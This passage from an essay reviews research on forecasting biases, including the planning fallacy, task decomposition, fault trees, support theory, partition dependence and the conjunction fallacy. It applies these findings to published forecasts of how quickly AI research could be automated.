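| A vacation | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| A week (last study) | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 |
| A single event | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

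The group that listed first made every prediction 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as the other group's. This removed the underestimate in the two weekly predictions. For the weekend, the vacation and the single event, it turned a small underestimate into an overestimate, the largest being 48% for the weekend.

Even the weekly results are weaker than they look. In the first study, the people who made a list first also spent more than the others. If they had spent $131, as the other group did, their prediction would have been 30% too high.

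In the first study, people bought only about half of the things they had listed, and about half of what they bought was not on the list. The totals were right on average because unforeseen purchases replaced listed ones that people never made. The lists were also a poor guide to who would spend the most. For the weekend, the correlation between predicted and actual spending fell from 0.80 to 0.19 when people made lists.

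These studies are about spending, not time, but unlike most of the experiments on time, they tested listing where people were not already far too optimistic. Listing made the predictions worse in those cases.

### Planning backward from the goal

Project managers often recommend starting a plan at its last step and working back to the present. In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues compared this with planning forward and with planning in whatever order people liked. All participants wrote down the steps of their plan, so the experiments measured the effect of the order, not of listing the steps. The table shows how much time participants expected to have left before the deadline.

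| Task | Planned backward | Planned forward | No order given |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imagined date (232 students) | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| An imagined 12-page paper (136 students) | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project (147 students) | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project (187 online workers) | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments. They listed significantly more steps only when planning a date, about 13 instead of 11 or 12, and they did not expect to work significantly more hours in any experiment. They seem to have allowed for more delays from outside the task. They also expected more obstacles in the first two experiments, but this difference disappeared when people planned projects of their own.

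Only the last experiment has actual finishing times. Among people who completed their projects, the bias almost disappeared for those who planned backward, who expected to finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early. Those who planned forward expected to finish 3.9 days early and finished 2.0 days early, while those with no instructions expected to finish 3.0 days early and finished 1.8 days early.

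Only about half of this improvement came from less optimistic predictions, and the rest came from backward planners finishing sooner than everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, although the combined effect was. Backward planning may help people finish their own work sooner, but that effect can't help a forecaster predict somebody else's project.

### Whole projects and parts in software estimation

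Of the kinds of everyday work in which researchers have compared the two approaches, software development is the most like AI research. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of software projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun in most surveys is 30–40%.

In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997), Connolly and Dean asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to write specific programs, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. Some estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Jørgensen reports in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004) that splitting the work improved accuracy in only one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments.

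Connolly and Dean's clearest result was that the students were overconfident. They also asked the students for ranges, and almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails, where only one or two in a hundred should have been. Splitting the project into subtasks did not make the ranges more realistic, nor did rewording the questions or training the students. Only a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits helped.

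Jørgensen studied seven teams of professionals at a large consultancy, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Each team estimated two real projects from their specifications, one as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its activities. The company had just finished project A and was a few weeks from finishing project B, but the teams had known nothing about either beforehand.

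| Team | Project A (took 1,340 hours) | Error | Project B (took 766 hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920, by parts | 43% | 1,344, as a whole | 75% |
| 2 | 1,054, by parts | 21% | 960, as a whole | 25% |
| 3 | 1,152, by parts | 14% | 860, as a whole | 12% |
| 4 | 1,496, by parts | 12% | 1,600, as a whole | 109% |
| 5 | 2,200, as a whole | 64% | 1,168, by parts | 52% |
| 6 | 540, as a whole | 60% | 760, by parts | 1% |
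| 7 | 1,500, as a whole | 12% | 1,070, by parts | 40% |

The estimates by parts were more accurate on average, but not longer. Their average error was 23% instead of 45% for project A and 31% instead of 55% for project B. The two methods gave almost the same average for project A (1,406 and 1,413 hours), and the estimates by parts were about 190 hours lower for project B. So the improvement came from avoiding estimates that were far too low or too high, such as 540 or 2,200 hours for a job that took 1,340, rather than from adding forgotten work. When a team adds up many separate guesses, some of the errors cancel out.

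Other differences between the two methods may have contributed. Teams had about 90 minutes to estimate by parts but 60 to estimate a whole project, and most had little experience with estimating a project as a whole. They spent half of their discussion on understanding the specification when they worked by parts, compared with less than a third when they estimated the whole project. Jørgensen treated the study as exploratory and did not test whether the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

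Ten of the 14 estimates were too high. Jørgensen's explanation is that both projects were smaller than the company's average, and that uncertain people sensibly move their estimates towards a typical project. The same habit could make a sum of parts too high. If a team moves its estimate for each small activity towards the length of a typical activity, it will overestimate the small ones, and therefore overestimate a project that consists mostly of them.

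Two teams that estimated a whole project remembered similar projects and how much work those had taken. Both teams' estimates were within 12%, while the other five whole-project estimates were off by 67% on average. This result comes from only two teams, but it suggests that estimating a project as a whole works well for people who know of a close precedent, and that everyone else should estimate by parts.

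The teams were as overconfident as Connolly and Dean's students. They gave a minimum and a maximum for each project and were on average 86% sure that the true figure lay between them, but it did only 43% of the time. Both percentages were the same for the two methods.

Jørgensen chose projects that had fairly complete specifications and ended up close to them, so his study can't show how well either method accounts for unlisted work. He found only one comparison besides Connolly and Dean's, by Moløkken. In it, professionals who estimated by parts were more optimistic and less accurate than those who estimated the whole.

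### From errands and software to AI research

The people in these experiments already knew the steps of the task, and a list helped them recall those steps. Students have dressed for an evening out many times, and the software teams built similar systems for a living. Nobody has done the research that leads from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, so a forecaster listing its steps can only recall the steps of today's research. Listing might therefore lengthen the estimate less than it does for Christmas shopping, even though the estimate omits more of the work.

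Two limits on the effect suggest that it may be weaker for AI forecasts. These forecasts often concern events years away, and Moher found a weaker effect for distant tasks. Much of the uncertainty in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance about whether an unsolved scientific problem stands between the first two milestones. If Carney and Ülkümen are right, dividing that kind of work into more steps may not lengthen estimates. A forecaster whose estimate stays the same after listing many steps therefore can't conclude that nothing was missing.

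It is also uncertain whether AI forecasters start out too optimistic. The planning fallacy is mainly about people's own projects, which they usually want to finish soon. Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that people who imagine a task from an observer's point of view are more willing to consider obstacles. AI forecasters mostly predict work that other people and AI systems will do, and some of them would rather it took longer. Peetz and colleagues found that listing a task's parts lengthened accurate estimates as readily as ones that were too short. So if a forecaster lists the parts of AI research and arrives at a later date, that alone is not evidence that the earlier date was wrong.

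In the formatting experiment, naming the slow characters raised the average estimate by half. If listing the parts of each task also raised every human-only time in the AI 2027 forecast by half, the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher would grow from four years of human work to six. With the same progress multipliers, the median for the whole path to superintelligence would rise from 13 months to between 19 and 20. That delay is substantial but small compared with the forecast's 80% range, which runs from three months to more than 70 years.

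A list of research tasks could also miss the delays that matter most. In Wiese and colleagues' last experiment, online workers accurately estimated their hours of work but not when they would finish. During a takeoff, overlooked waiting would cause far more delay than overlooked work that AI can speed up. A forecaster who adds 20 overlooked research tasks but leaves out the waiting may therefore still predict a date that is far too early.

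Knowing about similar projects probably does improve estimates. Friesdorf, in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, had people recall how long their own past projects had taken, and this reduced optimistic bias in three of four studies with 1,425 participants in total. That is a better record than listing a task's parts has, but no finished project resembles automated AI research closely enough for forecasters to rely on it as Jørgensen's two accurate teams relied on the projects they remembered. Jørgensen advises forecasters without a close precedent to estimate by parts, and those who do can expect fewer extreme errors.

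Overconfidence is the finding most likely to carry over to AI forecasts. It appeared among students and professionals, for whole projects and for parts, on jobs far more familiar than automating AI research. Dividing the work more finely did not reduce it in either study. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, the professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave an 80% range that ended at 2.1 years. A more detailed list of the work might have moved their median, but there is no reason from these experiments to think it would have made their range wide enough.

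## Do people notice what a list leaves out?

Forecasters usually know that their lists of steps are incomplete. They can allow for the missing steps with a catch-all such as "everything else", but in experiments people have made this allowance much too small, even when they knew the subject well and had just read that the list might be incomplete.

### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) reports a test of whether people notice when branches are missing, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results again. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a tree. Some students saw six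 named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told all the students that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
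| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other problems" with full allowance for missing branches | – | 47% | 61% |

The last row is the total the first group gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". The first group had given 39 percentage points to the branches missing from the first short tree, but students who saw that tree gave only 6 more points to "all other problems". Most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system. Students who saw the second short tree did slightly better, moving 28% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the first short tree.

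Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6%. The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 22%, half of the 44% it should have had. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, although the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. It is hard to say how much expertise helped because the groups were so small.

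The students had to divide up exactly 100 delays, so any they didn't assign to the catch-all went to another branch. Someone estimating how late a project will be has no fixed total, and can leave out the time for unlisted causes altogether. A second experiment came closer to this situation. People who saw a short tree, which listed fewer causes of trouble, also thought that a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This supports the view that coarse forecasts are too fast.

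Neither experiment compared the answers with records of real breakdowns. The "correct" share for the catch-all came from another group who saw more branches, and their answers may have been wrong too.

Halstead added a catch-all of this kind, a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff, to allow for "unknown serial bottlenecks". If he underestimated it by the same factor as the mechanics did, the chance should have been 50%. A model that put 20% on a takeoff in under six months would then fall to 10% instead of 15%. The comparison is loose because Halstead chose his figure just after finding a real omission, which may have made him more careful than someone filling in a diagram.

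### Why the catch-all stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people attribute so few faults to the catch-all branch. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and they think of few ignition faults when the tree has no ignition branch. The second is ambiguity about where a fault belongs. The full tree had loose battery terminals on one branch and defective ignition wiring on another, so a student who saw no ignition branch might have counted bad wiring as a battery problem. The third is credibility. A reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included the common causes and left out only rare ones.

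Russo and Kolzow measured availability by having people list causes of failure, and ambiguity by having them sort causes into branches. They also varied how credible the cover story was. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

The explanations have different consequences for AI forecasts. If a forecaster doesn't think of a step, the forecast omits it. But if the steps have broad names, the forecaster may have counted the unlisted work under one of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's four cases for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher add up to 100%, with nothing left for "something else". However, one of the four is an unsolved scientific problem, which could cover almost any surprise. They also divide research broadly, into selecting and implementing experiments, so data cleaning could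 count as implementation. A forecast with a few broad categories may therefore omit less than its short list suggests.

Credibility might excuse a reader who trusts a published list. It can't excuse the forecaster who wrote it.

Availability may also affect which steps a forecaster misses. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how many Americans die from each of 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. They overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated less dramatic ones that kill one person at a time, such as diabetes and emphysema. Two newspapers had a similar bias, running about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

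Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of things that could derail AGI includes war, pandemics, economic depression and regulation, all of which are often in the news. The AI Futures Project left retraining, which is routine, out of its takeoff model. This is a single case, but it fits the pattern of people listing newsworthy events and leaving out routine ones.

Even a complete list of parts can omit the connections between them. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. The engineers knew about every system but had not considered what could disable them all at once. The designers of the DC-10 airliner failed to realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. A forecaster who treats delays with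 a shared cause as independent makes the same error.

### Support theory

The car experiment is one of many in which people gave different probabilities to the same event when the description changed. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description, or hypothesis, has some amount of "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, then

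judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Listing the parts of a hypothesis usually increases its support, either because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or because it makes familiar ones more prominent. So listing the parts of A raises its judged probability, and listing the parts of B lowers it.

Consider the claim that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2028. Suppose that a forecaster sees 4 units of support for it and 6 for "later or never". Spelling out causes of delay, such as retraining and a shortage of computing power for experiments, raises the second figure to 9. Spelling out different routes to success raises the first to 6. With these invented numbers, the theory gives:

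| What the forecaster spells out | Support for "by 2028" | Support for "later or never" | Judged probability of "by 2028" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Causes of delay | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Routes to success | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Both | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The forecaster in this example learns nothing new about AI, but their answer ranges from 31% to 50%. Under support theory, then, whether a coarse forecast is too early or too late depends on which side the forecaster has described in more detail.

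A list of necessary steps is harder to classify. If a forecaster reads "collect data, train the model, test it" as three places where the project could fail, the list spells out ways to fail and should lower the probability of success they assign. If they read it as the path to success, it may make success easier to picture. That effect is closer to the conjunction fallacy, the error of finding a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it contains.

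### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Support theory makes separate claims about mentioning the parts of an event and about judging each part on its own. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, that can't both happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

For example, people give "homicide" no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". They give that longer description no more support than the total they give the two kinds of homicide when judging each separately. Both inequalities describe subadditivity, in which people judge a whole less likely than the sum of its parts.

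People's probabilities for a complete set of alternatives can add up to more than 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford about students who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, the researchers named one course the student had taken and asked for the probability that the student had a particular major. Only seven of the 115 people gave the four majors a total of 100% or less.

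According to support theory, this happens because people judge one major against "some other major" without going through the other three. Suppose each major would have 3 units of support on its own. The three alternatives should have 9 between them, but if lumping them together reduces this to 6, then each major gets 3 / (3 + 6), or 33%, and the four add up to 133%. When people compare two specific possibilities, their answers usually add up to 100%, as Brenner and Koehler (1999) note in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*. So the excess seems to come from the lumping, not from a general bias towards whatever the question names.

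People neglect the alternatives more when the possibility they are judging has strong evidence behind it. In Brenner and Koehler's election example, someone judging a popular incumbent may think only about why the incumbent could lose, while someone judging a weak challenger naturally thinks about each stronger candidate in turn. Evidence that fits every possibility can also raise all of the probabilities at once. In the experiment on majors, the totals were higher for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for untypical ones, such as modern physics. If a forecaster considers 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately as dates for automated AI research, an impressive new AI model might likewise raise all three probabilities, even if it is no reason to expect one date over another.

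Experts do this too. In 1995, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked physicians for the probabilities of various outcomes for a hypothetical patient with heart disease. The answers added up to 164% on average, as Hill reports in *Cognition in the woods* (2012). In a later study by Cahan and colleagues, 65% of physicians gave subadditive estimates for the possible causes of a patient's chest pain.

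### Search planners and the rest of the world

The police and volunteers who plan searches for lost people normally use a catch-all. They divide the search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one, or outside the area in what they call the "rest of the world". Hill writes that the most common reason a search takes too long is that the person had left the area and the planners were slow to extend it.

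Hill gave 32 trained planners a map and a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. The planners had each taken part in about 76 search and rescue incidents on average. They all first estimated the probabilities that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then judged five segments inside the area, and the other half judged five ways he could have left it. Finally, they all estimated the two overall probabilities again.

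| | Judged the five segments | Judged the five ways out |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate for the side they then divided | 82% (inside) | 19% (outside) |
| Sum of the five separate estimates | 107% | 72% |
| Outside the area, first estimate | 16% | 19% |
| Outside the area, second estimate | 14% | 22% |

The probabilities of the five ways out added up to nearly four times the original probability that the hunter had left. Individual totals varied widely, but 25 of the 32 planners gave their five parts a higher total than they had given the whole. Their overall estimates changed much less, and only 11 raised their overall probability for the side they had divided. The two groups' overall estimates still moved in opposite directions, as support theory implies, and the difference between the changes was statistically significant.

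Experienced planners were affected too. Eight of the 16 most experienced raised their overall estimate after judging the parts, compared with three of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Since the hunter was fictional, we can't say whether the changes were improvements.

A forecaster who reads a list of obstacles and then gives one overall probability of delay will probably change their original estimate by a few percentage points. A forecaster who estimates the probability of each obstacle and adds the results could get several times their original estimate. Hickman overestimated the chance that Xi Jinping would lose power in 2022 by adding separate estimates in this way.

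Scaling the numbers down to add up to 100% doesn't remove the problem. Hill's planners gave a total of 107% to the segments and 72% to the ways out. Scaling these down together would give the hunter a 40% chance of being outside, still about twice the planners' own overall estimate. Listing fewer ways out would probably have given a lower figure.

### When naming a part lowers the probability

Several experiments contradict the claim that listing parts never reduces support. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others estimated the probability of the same event, worded as Sarah hating "tarantulas or some other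 types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

| What the question named | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| The category only | 56.2 |
| A typical example, such as tarantulas | 57.3 |
| An untypical example, such as horses | 44.6 |

Naming a typical example made almost no difference, but naming an atypical one lowered the judgement by about 12 points. This drop is called superadditivity, and it is the reverse of what support theory implies. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* and concluded that support theory in its current form could not explain it.

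Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people asked about a category already think of its typical members, so naming one adds nothing. Naming an untypical member makes people consider a case with little evidence behind it, and they may average this case with the stronger ones instead of adding it to them. The example had to be part of the question to have this effect. Other students memorised a list containing the word "horses" before answering the plain question, and their answers averaged 55.0, close to the average for students who had seen no example.

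Another, simpler cause may be that a longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. In six studies, *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that listing details can make an event seem less likely, especially if people could easily have thought of the details anyway.

The effect of a list depends on whether it reminds people of something they had forgotten and would take seriously. In one of support theory's clearest successes, people gave a higher probability that a trial would end without a guilty verdict when the question mentioned a hung jury, which many of them had probably overlooked. Retraining is a similar case for AI forecasts, so naming it should make delay seem more likely. But asking about "delay because of a pandemic, an economic depression or anything else" might make delay seem less likely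 than asking about delay alone, because the two named causes are unlikely.

People can also give a low probability to both sides of a question. In one experiment, some people estimated the probability that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and others estimated the probability that gasoline has the lower one. The average answers added up to less than 100%, probably because people knew little about either liquid and neither claim seemed well supported. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in one set of experiments and extended support theory to allow for both. Forecasters who know little about automated AI research might similarly give low probabilities both to its arriving by 2028 and to its arriving later or never. Asking both questions would show whether the answers add up to less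 than 100%.

### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories also affects the probabilities people give. Someone with no information about any of K categories would naturally give each a probability of 1/K. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) finds that people stay too close to these equal shares even when they do have information, and suggests that they start from equal shares and adjust too little. As a result, the probability they give an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

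A simple formula shows how this works. Let p be the probability that a forecaster would give after full consideration, and let λ be the weight that equal shares keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If m of the K categories belong to the event, then

judged probability = λ × m/K + (1 − λ) × p

Suppose a forecaster's considered probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 is 20% and λ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration.

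| Categories in the question | Share of categories before 2029 | Judged probability of "by 2028" |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028; later or never | 1 of 2 | 29% |
| By 2028; 2029–30; 2031–35; 2036–50; later or never | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Each half of 2027 and of 2028; later or never | 4 of 5 | 38% |

Dividing the early years into more periods raises the probability people give to an early date, and dividing up the later years lowers it. This could matter in surveys that ask people to spread probability over preset periods. It matters less when forecasters start with a median and a range of dates, as many AI forecasters do, because they don't have to fill in categories.

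Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, which let them express how little they knew, but their answers still depended on the number of categories. A recent replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported partition dependence overall but found that it varies with context more than expected. The size of the effect in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its size in a forecast.

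Partition dependence probably contributed to the results with the car. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the tree more importance when it was divided into two, but the catch-all is a single category however many causes it has to cover. The pull towards equal shares can't fully explain why students who saw the first short tree gave the catch-all only 14%, since an equal share was 25%. Even if the same pull had inflated the answers on the full tree, the formula would still put the catch-all at about 20% or more. The students must also have overlooked or discounted the missing causes, or counted some of them under other branches.

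Kokotajlo and Lifland's probabilities for the four cases between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher were 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, all fairly close to an equal share of 25%. They may have found the cases about equally plausible. If equal shares did influence them, the effect was probably modest. Merging the two cases that involve new training environments would leave three, and with λ at 0.3, the probability of no gap would rise from 15% to 17.5%.

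## Does a more detailed story seem more likely?

A list of obstacles makes people think of several ways in which a forecast could fail. A story follows a single path, with causes, characters and dates. Each added event lowers its probability, yet people often find the longer version more believable. This is the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a statement that two things are both true, and for any events A and B,

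P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In the best-known test, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students were judging how well each statement fitted the description. When they left the description out, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

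### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

A plausible cause can have the same effect as a good description. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul for the probabilities of events in the following year. Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. In each group, some people judged an outcome by itself, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

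| Group | Outcome | Average for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

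The forecasters rated a diplomatic break following an invasion as more than three times as likely as a break for any reason. All three differences were statistically significant. Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody could notice the contradiction.

Someone forecasting AI progress could make the same mistake. "Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027" might sound less likely than "China steals the leading company's model, the race intensifies, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027".

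### Objections about how people read the questions

Someone who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer people then made the error, but 57% of a new group of 75 still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. The forecasters in Istanbul can't have misread the statements in this way, because they never saw the two versions side by side.

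They may instead have answered the easier question of how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people did this deliberately. They suggested that the higher figure for the easier question comes to mind first and raises their answer.

The word "probable" is another source of doubt, since in everyday speech it can mean something like "plausible". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made this argument in a dispute with Tversky and Kahneman, which Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. One experiment avoided the word. Students could win $25 by picking a sequence that then came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green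 in front and so can't come up more often.

Gigerenzer also pointed out that people make fewer errors when they count cases. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first. When people instead estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. So wording explains part of the effect, but people also make the error when they bet their own winnings on the answer.

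None of these replies shows which of the forecasters' averages was wrong. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland learned from the longer question another way a diplomatic break could happen, and had good reason to give a higher estimate. The average for the short question may therefore have been too low, as support theory implies, and the average for the longer one reasonable. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little evidence about which average was wrong, because events with a probability below 1% seldom happen.

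### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference.

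In an earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues, people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards considered it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite similar results for social theories, sports and people's own success at puzzles. In one case the effect lasted at least a week.

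Derek Koehler, one of the psychologists behind support theory, proposed a reason in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. As they do, they look for supporting facts, read ambiguous ones in its favour and neglect alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it.

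Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining a different outcome would undo the effect. They gave 307 students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had made two risky choices and two cautious ones on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why one link might exist, others explained two different links in turn, and a control group did arithmetic. All of them then rated the true relationship from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (risk-takers do much better), with 7 meaning no relationship.

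| What the students explained | Average rating | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 | −0.17 |
| Why there is no relationship | 8.1 | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| Any two of these | 8.2 to 8.9 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining one outcome moved the students' ratings about two points toward that outcome. Explaining a second outcome removed the shift, whichever pair of outcomes they explained. Students were about equally confident in their ratings in every group, so those with biased ratings were apparently unaware of the bias.

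A second explanation reduced bias even when it favoured the same side. In another experiment, 548 students read about two fictional football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Students who explained a big win for Medway predicted that Medway would do well. Those who explained both a big win and a narrow win for Medway were much less biased towards it (0.10 instead of 0.40 on a standardised scale), although they still remembered mostly facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman believe that a second version reminds people that events could have gone differently, which leads them to think of other possibilities themselves. In a third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible the alternative was.

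The remedy may remove less of the bias than these results suggest. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a similar 1982 experiment by Anderson, in which a second explanation reduced the bias but people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Litchfield and Fan's own participants had to work out why employees at a burger chain were stealing. Writing more than one explanation made them more willing to gather information before acting, but it also made some of them feel they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations.

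### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Businesses hire consultants to lead them through several detailed scenarios, hoping to become less sure of any single one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts and reported the results in a 2005 book. He had collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas, were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

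Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, experts estimated the probability that Canada would break up. They then worked through branching scenarios that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility, and gave a probability for each. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to 1.0 before the exercise and to an average of 1.58 after it, when the foxes' total was 2.09.

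Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the future of Japan's economy. Econlib (2006) reports that the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. These findings are worrying for AI forecasting, in which specialists write detailed scenarios of enormous change.

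Probabilities that add up to more than 100% must be reduced, and how experts reduced them affected their accuracy. Suppose an expert first gives a break-up of Canada 20% and a united Canada 80%. After the exercise, these become 70% and 88%, a total of 158%. Scaling both down in proportion leaves the break-up at 44%, more than twice the original figure. Hedgehogs tended to return to their first answers, but foxes kept some of the change. Canada stayed together, and after the adjustment the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

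LeCompte calls the evidence that accuracy fell "limited", and it does depend on very few events. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. If they had accepted it, the same exercise might have improved the experts' forecasts. Tetlock's experts also gave a separate probability for every branch, and doing that was enough to inflate the search planners' totals without any story.

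### Why AI 2027 is a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a concrete scenario partly because they find claims about the future frustratingly vague. Specific predictions let people check years later who was right. They also say that describing the whole path made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes realise that a possibility was more or less likely than they had thought. Another reason, which Lifland gave on AXRP, is that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and people are more likely to read it to the end. The experiments on imagining suggest that feeling more real could also make the events seem more probable.

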